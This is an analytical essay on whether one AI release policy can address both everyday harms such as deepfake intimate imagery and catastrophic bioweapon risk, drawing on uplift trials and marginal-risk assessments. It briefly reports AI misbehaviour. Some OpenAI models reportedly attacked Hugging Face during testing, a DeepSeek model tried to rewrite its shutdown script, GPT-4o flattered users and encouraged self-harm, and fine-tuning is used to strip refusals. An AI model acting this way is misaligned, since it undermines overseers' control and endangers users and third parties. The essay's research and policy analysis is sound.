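# Whether one AI model-release policy can cover both everyday harms and catastrophic risks

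## Release policies and the two kinds of harm

A release policy is a developer's or government's rules for who may use an AI model, in what form and on what conditions. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or an image. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and answer requests from there, or publish it for anyone to download. There are also several arrangements in between.

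Two kinds of harm dominate the argument over which release policy to choose. People already use AI image tools to make sexual pictures of classmates, colleagues and former partners. Many researchers and officials also fear that a capable enough model could help someone build a biological weapon, which might happen once or never. Whoever approves a release has to consider both harms, and it is not at all clear that the same rules suit both.

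### What the developer keeps at each step

A release channel is the form in which a developer offers a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and most later accounts use some version of this gradient.

At the closed end of the release spectrum, only the developer's own staff use the model, and they can log what it does, retrain it and switch it off. Accidents can still harm outsiders, and a policy that starts on release day is too late to cover them. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

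A hosted app, such as a chatbot, lets people use the model through an interface that the developer controls, without giving them the model file. The developer can monitor traffic, refuse a request, close an account or replace the model for everybody at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one.

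An application programming interface (API) lets other people's software send requests to the model. The developer still sees each request and can limit how many an account makes or cut the account off. But the developer knows less about the person making the request, who may be a customer of another company's app or may be using a stolen access key.

Some APIs also offer fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. The customer uploads examples and gets a private variant that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the examples, reject the job, or withdraw the variant later. But it has less control over the model's behaviour, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's trained refusals even when the customer means no harm. Casper and colleagues also list detecting deliberately disguised training examples as an open problem.

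Vetted access limits a model to approved users, and a developer can apply it to almost any release channel. It works well for hosted models because the developer can revoke access. According to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, some companies give security researchers special access for defensive work, though academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. Vetting is weak when the developer shares the weights, because a researcher who has the file can give a copy to someone else and the developer may never know.

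Vetting is often part of a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and, before each step, reviews what has happened so far. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

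The last release option is open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and modify on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the term is narrower than "open source", since many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, identifies three consequences of publishing weights. Users can customise the model beyond what the developer intended. The developer can no longer see what users do or stop them. And people can run the model on their own hardware, which lets a hospital keep patient data on site but also hides misuse.

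OpenAI could not handle its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the way it handled GPT-4o. The model is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A hosting platform can also take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, considers such removals a real obstacle for casual offenders. They are a much smaller obstacle for a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. Licences do not restore control either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly forbade.

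### Why a content filter protects only the hosted copy

A content filter is usually a separate program from the model. One filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, another checks the answer before it reaches the user, and either can stop the exchange. On a hosted service, both run on the company's servers, so the user cannot switch them off. The user can only try to word a request so that it gets past the filters, which sometimes works.

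Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the developer's server. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but the user decides whether to run it, and leaving it out is trivial. Filters, account checks and usage monitoring are therefore service-layer safeguards, which the model's host runs and which are not part of the weights. Another company that hosts the downloaded model can choose to add its own filters.

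Trained refusals, by contrast, are stored in a model's weights and are copied with them, but fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The service layer's effect will vary with the model and the behaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40 per cent without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. These figures are second-hand and concern the model's own conduct, not misuse by its users. Still, a reviewer who had looked only at the hosted version would have approved a system that behaves rather differently from the one people can download.

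DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, accounts for this gap. It requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights, and tests without service-layer guardrails for every model the company plans to publish. A day later, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noted in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

### Release and access

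People may still be unable to use a file after it is published. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can use it in practice), and they break access down along three axes.

Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B requires at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a small version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Technical usability is the skill a user needs, and a good interface can reduce the skill needed to almost nothing. Utility is what the model can do for a given person once it runs, such as work in their language or produce images.

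Ease of use can matter more for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. A "nudify" app puts a simple interface on top of an image generator, and minors have used such apps against other minors. The interface makes most of this harm possible, since few schoolchildren would set up an image model by themselves. Ease of use matters less in a chemical or biological attack, because the attacker also needs materials, equipment and a procedure that works in practice. Governments may therefore have more success using downstream controls against nudify apps than against such attacks. These controls are rules for hosts, apps, platforms or users instead of the model's developer.

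### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Everyday harm is harm that already occurs often and falls on individual victims. The main case is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated such images of them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass casualties or comparable large-scale damage, though laws differ on how much damage counts as catastrophic.

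Everyday harms and catastrophic risks differ in how often the harm happens, how many people one event harms, whether it has happened yet, and who bears it.

| Case | Frequency | People harmed per event | Already occurred? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate or abusive imagery | High | Usually one or a few | Yes | The person shown, most often a woman, girl or child |
| AI-assisted fraud | High | One, or many in a single campaign | Yes | Whoever pays, whether a person or a firm |
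| Ordinary cyberattack | High | One organisation and those who rely on it | Yes | The owner, its customers, sometimes the public |
| AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties | No known case | Possibly thousands or more | No | Anyone, including people with no link to the attacker |

The "no" in the last row deserves some caution. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet happened, but that this was not evidence of safety because the models keep improving.

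Everyday harms are frequent, but they can also be severe. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or generated by AI, belongs in this class because offenders produce it continually and a single image typically shows one child or a few. Generating it is among the gravest uses of AI systems. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for doing so. Labeling the images as AI-generated does not solve the problem, because they do harm even when every viewer knows that a machine made them.

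Many thousands of events with one victim each can add up to more suffering than a single disaster. A policy that ranks harms by the worst single event will put CSAM near the bottom, however grave the abuse, because it doesn't add up harm across events.

The middle rows of the table show harms that are hard to classify as either everyday or catastrophic. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to trick executives into transferring millions, and to get smaller sums from people who thought a relative was calling. Each case looks like everyday harm, but the same tools let one group approach large numbers of people at once, and a large enough fraud campaign becomes a problem for a whole banking system.

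Cyberattacks are even harder to classify. Criminals often break into companies, harming a single firm and its customers, but the skills involved overlap with those needed to attack a hospital network or an electricity supplier. Testing a model's capabilities cannot show which kind of attack a user intends. The Hugging Face intrusion fits neither class well because it had already happened and hit one company, but no human attacker had chosen the target. The four properties therefore sort the clear cases, but for those in between, policy-makers have to decide whether to judge a capability by its usual effects or its worst ones.

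### What "one policy" could mean

The central question is whether one release policy for a given model can suit both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. A policy suits both if someone who cared about only one of them, whichever it was, would still have good reason to choose it. That judgment depends on how much protection the policy adds, given what existing tools already make possible, and on the burden it places on legitimate users. A policy that controls one kind of harm and merely avoids worsening the other fails this test.

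"One policy" could mean four things, and the answer may differ for each.

One policy could mean one threshold, a measured level of capability or risk above which a model is not released. A threshold is probably the hardest part of a policy to share between the two kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.x, which is old and small by current standards, among the image models commonly used for deepfakes. A general capability limit low enough to block it would also block nearly every model published since, while a limit based on help with weapons would allow it.

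A single release policy could mean one set of safeguards. On a hosted service, the same filtering system can screen for both questions about pathogens and requests to undress someone in a photograph. If the developer releases that system with downloadable weights, it protects against neither, because users can run the model without it.

A shared review procedure is less demanding than a shared standard. The same committee could follow the same steps before every release, with the same power to refuse, but apply different tests and grounds for refusal to each kind of harm.

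The fourth possibility is one statute, which could put duties on model developers in one chapter and on app-makers or image-sharing platforms in another. A national statute would have limited reach over model weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, calls the management of open-weight misuse a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders once the weights are released. Within one country, a legislature could pass a single law, assign reviews to a single body, and still set two thresholds.

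## Observed harm and forecast harm as evidence

Whoever sets a threshold for releasing a model needs evidence about the harm the threshold should prevent. For AI-made intimate images, the evidence comes from victims, police officers and the websites where the images appear. No one is known to have caused mass casualties with AI's help, so evidence about that risk comes from tests of models, experiments with volunteers, and forecasts.

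The evidence on intimate images clearly shows that harm is happening, but it does little to establish which model release led to it. Researchers studying catastrophic risk know exactly which model they tested, but nobody can say how likely its abilities are to lead to an attack.

### Counts of abusive images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. In January 2026 it reported that its analysts had discovered 26,362 per cent more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many. The videos often showed real and recognisable children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes the figure in a revision made that month. A rise that steep almost certainly began from a very small number, so the figure is evidence of how fast the videos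 spread, not of how many exist.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) collects the foundation's earlier counts. In 2023 the foundation's analysts found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on one dark-web forum in a single month, and classified 27 per cent as illegal under UK law. In 2024 the foundation received 380 per cent more actionable reports containing AI-generated abuse material than in 2023.

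These counts can't be added up into a number of victims, because they use different units (videos, images, reports) and one report can cover a single image or a great many. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that its total also covers grooming guides and nudify apps.

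The counts probably miss a great deal. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites the foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where moderation and detection are unlikely. An offender who keeps the images on his own computer will not appear in any count unless the police seize the computer. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that realistic fakes are hard to tell from photographs, so analysts may record some of them as ordinary abuse material. Growth figures, however, can be too high, because analysts who look harder for AI material will find more of it even if offenders make no more than before.

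Surveys detect some harms that nobody reports. The ten-country survey of AI-made intimate images does this, though it can't count victims who don't know the images exist. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, the child-protection organisation where Portnoff works, in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This figure is not a rate of offending, because a whole class can know about the same offender. In another survey, 56 per cent of law enforcement professionals had come across nudify tools used on minors, which measures how many officers have encountered the problem, not how many children have.

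The harm clearly exists, although its size is very uncertain. A charity's analysts, an American reporting centre, police officers and the public all describe the same kind of abuse, and they have different reasons for getting the numbers wrong.

### From image models to video models

A count of abusive images usually doesn't show which model made them. Kamachee and colleagues instead start with the models that developers released and look at what people did with each one.

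Before 2022, people could make fake nudes with photo-editing software or with the nudify tools that spread from 2017, but the work took skill or the results looked unconvincing. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turned a short description into a nearly photorealistic picture. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data, filtered requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. Some researchers got past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people at scale.

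Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with open weights. It had trained the model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web that contained pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The release came with a licence and a filter for sexual content, but neither did much to prevent misuse.

At first, people used Stable Diffusion mostly to make sexual images of celebrities. Over the following months, other developers published tools for adapting the model to a particular person and added simple interfaces, and the abuse spread to people who were not famous. These later tools are therefore partly responsible. But most of them needed a model that people could download and modify, so a hosted model like DALL-E 2 would not have worked.

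The contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion is probably the best evidence that a developer's choices at release affect this kind of harm. OpenAI and Stability AI released these image generators within four months of each other, and the abuse mostly involved Stable Diffusion. The comparison can't isolate the effect of open weights, though, because OpenAI, unlike Stability AI, had also cleaned its training data.

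Stability AI's next model gives some idea of what the training data contributed. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, also had open weights, but Stability AI had filtered adult images out of its training set. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing platform for sexual content from both generations and found more than 179,000 image results for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models. They also counted 37,075 versions of 1.x modified for sexual content and 186 of 2.x, a 199-fold difference, and they call this a success for data filtering.

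Most of that difference arose because people avoided the newer models for nearly everything, not just sexual images. The researchers also report the ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions, which was 0.49 for the older models and 0.20 for the newer ones. This implies roughly 76,000 non-sexual versions of 1.x and only about 930 of 2.x. The ratio fell by more than half, which is a real reduction but far smaller than 199-fold. Some users wrote on forums that they had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't make sexual images. In that case, the filter also caused part of the wider drop, but the search counts can't show how much.

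Kamachee and colleagues identified ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each family's name on three sexual and three non-sexual Reddit forums, on the model-sharing platform, and in an archive of the platform's content. They compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

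Two model families accounted for about 86 per cent of the results on the sexual forums. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40 per cent, compared with 16 per cent on the ordinary forums, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion had 46 per cent, compared with 24 per cent. On the model-sharing platform, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos and 91 per cent of the rest, so its large share of the sexual videos there mainly reflects its large share of all videos.

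The study therefore gives good evidence for one part of its main claim, that a few open-weight models account for most sexual AI video, at least in the communities it covered. Its evidence for the other part, about non-consensual images, is weaker. The results were for sexual content in general, much of which may show consenting or invented adults, so the study had to assume that non-consensual images follow the same pattern.

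It is harder to show that these models dominate because their developers safeguarded them poorly. Alibaba said it had filtered inappropriate material from all of Wan's training data, but gave no details and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. The filter may have been weak, or filtering may protect video models less than the Stable Diffusion case suggests. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply. None of the ten had reported testing what its model would do after someone fine-tuned it on sexual material. Weeks after the data collection ended, users of Grok, a hosted model from xAI, made sexualised images on a huge scale, so keeping the weights private is not enough by itself.

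### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Biological weapons have no comparable history, so a developer has to estimate what people might do with a model before anyone does it. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

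For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model could browse the web during these tasks. For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, exercises where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. The team then ran the same evaluations on the retrained models and several other models.

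OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, one of its hosted models. Even after the malicious training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" in both fields. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, and found that it might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but did not substantially advance it. The company says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

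This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because an attacker's fine-tuning may remove its refusals. Kamachee and colleagues found no equivalent test in the reports on ten video models.

But "worst case" here means the worst that one team achieved in the summer of 2025. The tools and training methods that people can combine with the published weights keep improving, so an attacker in 2027 could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

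The tests also measure only one step on the way to a disaster. An attacker who gets correct answers from a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. If a model's score on a biology test doubles, the chance of an attack might rise a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether a lack of knowledge had been holding attackers back, which a test of the model alone can't show.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

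An uplift study comes closer to answering that question, because it measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked alone through five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. The virus was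 a harmless one that laboratories use to deliver genes. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The researchers had planned for a large difference and had asked subject experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result.

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
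| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The people with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Their success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

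The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that AI helped. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller steps give more information, because more people completed them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a tenfold benefit from these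 models looks very unlikely.

Because participants were randomly assigned, a clear difference between the groups could be attributed to AI, which is not possible with incident counts. But the trial differed greatly from a real attack, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, while a real group would have to obtain its own equipment and get every stage to work in sequence. A real group might also include someone with a biology degree and have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

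### How far the models have moved since

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025, when the participants had about two weeks left. These models are now well over a year old, and how much their age matters depends on why they gave the participants so little help.

One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better chatbots will not change the result much.

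But the advice itself was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. The mid-2025 models' errors included recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle in addition to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, and developers have since reduced it. The old transcripts can't show whether a novice with good advice would have finished the work, but Hong and colleagues' result is now a weak guide to what current models can do for a beginner.

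Results for work on a computer were quite different, even in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. The study was small, with 57 participants in two groups, and a few of them found some of the test questions online. It used much the same generation of models as the laboratory trial, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the kind of work.

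That gap may be narrowing. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out several steps by themselves, on three biology tasks, including writing programs for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks, and in follow-up experiments a robot running a program written by an older OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. A novice with poor manual skills and access to such a robot would need less tacit knowledge than the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial did.

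Developers have also started to test models on ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and lists areas where the models still fall short. The models again worked alone, and no novices took part.

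A newer human study shows how hard it is to get a firm answer in time for a release. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection ran a trial in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a competing model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection used the results in its risk assessment, but says that they were not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial ran for eight weeks with 153 people, and its result was still inconclusive. By the time they published it in February 2026, the leading developers had released newer models.

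### The Belfer Center's forecasts

Forecasters try to cover the steps that tests and trials leave out, such as who would attack and with which model. In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and other researchers published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, sketches two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

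In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the work. Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from recent AI laws. He expects the danger to come from biological, chemical or cyber attacks, which companies and government institutes already concentrate on. He also expects that the attackers will probably have used an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

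That last prediction will be hard to disprove. It would be wrong only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards, and few people would call a model's safeguards good after a successful attack. It also covers only how an attack would happen, and gives no probability of one.

Expert forecasts in this field warrant some caution. The experts and forecasters whom Hong and colleagues consulted expected AI to more than double the success rate, and predicted five times as many successes in the AI group as occurred. They were forecasting the result of a controlled experiment with a fixed end date. A first terrorist attack of a new kind is much harder to predict, and forecasters get no practice at it.

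The pre-mortem is more useful as a list of things to check. If it is right that a distributor's mistakes could contribute to an attack, a government can look for those mistakes now, without knowing how likely the attack is.

### Whether policy should wait for observed harm

Some people argue that governments should deal with the harms they can see. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) argues that American officials in the late 1990s were so taken with stories of technological doom that they paid too little attention to the growing threat from Islamic extremists. He sees officials repeating the mistake with AI. On this view, focusing on catastrophic scenarios uses attention and money that could go to people who are already victims.

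The record so far gives this position some support. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early studies besides the laboratory trial. OpenAI tested 100 participants with GPT-4 and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Terrorism specialists also tend to expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important. If that is right, smaller attacks will probably come before any very large one, and governments will have time to respond.

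Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to disprove with trial results. If a weak model does badly in a trial, someone worried about catastrophe can always answer that the next model will do better. Developers and users would then face restrictions that no trial result could justify lifting.

The case against waiting for evidence of harm is that the first harm observed might be the catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the habit of judging future risks only by what has happened before. Analysts have not thought of many of the worst outcomes from AI, so there is no past record of them. *Dark Speculation* proposes that experts write detailed scenarios and that others estimate, as insurers do, how likely each one is and what it would cost.

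Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price terrorist attacks that have not happened. He wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The comparison holds better for the size of losses than for their likelihood. An insurer can estimate fairly well what an explosion in a particular city would destroy, but how often to expect one is largely a guess, and even more so for an AI-assisted epidemic.

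Intimate imagery is a better argument against waiting for evidence, because governments and companies did wait. LAION published its training set in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, by which time models trained on it had spread. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, people still commonly use models trained on the original.

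Anyone who had seen how Stable Diffusion was misused could have predicted much the same for a capable open-weight video model with weak safeguards, and the foundation's count for 2025 suggests that the prediction would have been right. This kind of forecast is much stronger than a forecast of an engineered epidemic because it is only one step from a well-documented case involving the same kind of offender and the same kind of tool.

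Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be warning signs before a catastrophe. For cyberattacks, there already are. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from four large companies broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. There are also a few early signs for terrorism. Juelich, who also worked on the pre-mortem, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations. That is a real harm, but it is far below the pre-mortem's threshold, and it fits the gradual change that CSIS expects at least as well as it fits a sudden disaster. For biological attacks, there may be no smaller incidents to learn from, because a failed attempt could stay secret and a successful one could spread before anyone knew that AI had played a part.

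A rule that requires documented victims before a developer must hold back a model would be reasonable for most everyday harms but reckless for biological ones. A rule based on capability alone would be too strict for images, because it would block nearly every model. For images, it is more useful to measure how much work the misuse takes and how many people do it. For biology, a developer will have to act on capability tests and small trials, and accept that some of its precautions will prove unnecessary.

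The same kind of test could be used for both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could make it do, and a developer of video models could retrain its model on legal adult images to measure how quickly the safeguards fail. In most countries, the developer could not run the equivalent test for CSAM, because making the images would be a crime.

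## How much a release adds to existing risk

A developer may know that a model can do something harmful without knowing how much harm withholding it would prevent. If people can already do the same thing with other tools, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for the risks of greater openness.

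Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to reliably quantify the total. An evaluator can still compare two models or two groups of people.

Early work on biological weapons was flawed because it lacked such a comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 study that concluded language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. The study had not checked what the same people could find with a search engine. A later RAND study did include an internet-only group, and found no significant difference between it and the groups that used a language model.

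### Six steps applied to two models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open weights. They adapted the steps from computer security, where analysts describe an attacker before they judge a defence. An assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The assessor then describes how much of this harm people already cause without open models, and what already protects against it. The fourth step is to present evidence that open models add to the existing risk. The last two are to judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and to state the assumptions behind the analysis.

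Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for intimate images and for software that finds security flaws automatically. They did not do so for biology, but they graded a 2023 paper on the subject, and their criticisms indicate what a full assessment would need. The table applies the steps to both main cases and includes later evidence.

| Step | Open-weight image model | Open-weight language model with biological knowledge |
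|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures | An untrained person or an organised group tries to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| Existing risk | Photo editing and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Published research, web search and the models already online |
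| Existing defences | Platforms remove known images, partly through the charity scheme StopNCII | Controls on materials and DNA synthesis; the difficulty of laboratory work |
| Evidence of added risk | Strong: people adapt open models to a particular victim, and non-experts can use the result | Mixed: no clear gain in the laboratory in 2025, large gains on computer-based tasks |
| Ease of defence | Very hard for models that run on a phone; easier at the sites that share adapted models and images | Better screening of DNA orders and filtered training data would help |
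| Main assumptions | Older models stay in use; offenders can move to private channels | Trials with novices say something about real attackers; laboratory skill stays scarce |

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for intimate images and low for finding software flaws automatically. For biology, they found the research insufficient. They graded seven published analyses of misuse, and only one, on CSAM, covered all six steps of their risk-assessment framework. That analysis found that less than 1 per cent of the CSAM on the forums studied was photorealistic and computer-generated, and this low starting point helps to explain why the later growth figures are so steep. The biology paper did not compare the models with information on the internet, or examine whether people could get around the safeguards on closed models.

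Later evidence has strengthened the finding on images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women, and the targets included Instagram users without large followings. One downloaded variant can produce any number of fakes without the separate work that each one takes in Photoshop. The number of downloads does not measure the number of victims, and the count leaves out variants that people share privately.

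Counting images misses some of the added harm. In Tech Brew's October 2024 interview *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Bommasani said that a tenfold rise in CSAM leaves police unable to tell which images show real children who need rescuing. Photo-editing software never produced fakes on that scale.

The finding on cybersecurity is the most outdated. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. AI agents carried out break-ins in 2026, so a lack of incidents can no longer justify a low risk rating, though those attacks do not establish how much risk open weights in particular add.

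In October 2024, Bommasani still saw no material new evidence on biology. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Novices using AI have also made large gains on computer-based biology problems, so the old summary that no study had found a significant gain over using the internet alone is out of date. But Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

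The six steps work for both kinds of harm, but they can lead to awkward results if a developer looks only at the strength of the evidence and not at what refusing a release would achieve. The evidence of added risk is strongest for images, where refusing one more release may achieve the least because the older models already run on ordinary laptops. A refusal could achieve more for biology, despite the weaker evidence, if no comparable model is available without safeguards.

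That is partly why *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, by some of the same researchers, favored acting further downstream against non-consensual intimate images. The model-sharing site Civitai had let users offer rewards for the best model for making non-consensual pornography of a real person. Closing such a scheme reduces the harm whatever base model people use. Developers of new models still bear responsibility, since a more realistic video generator can add considerably to the harm an old image generator already allows.

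### When each release raises the baseline

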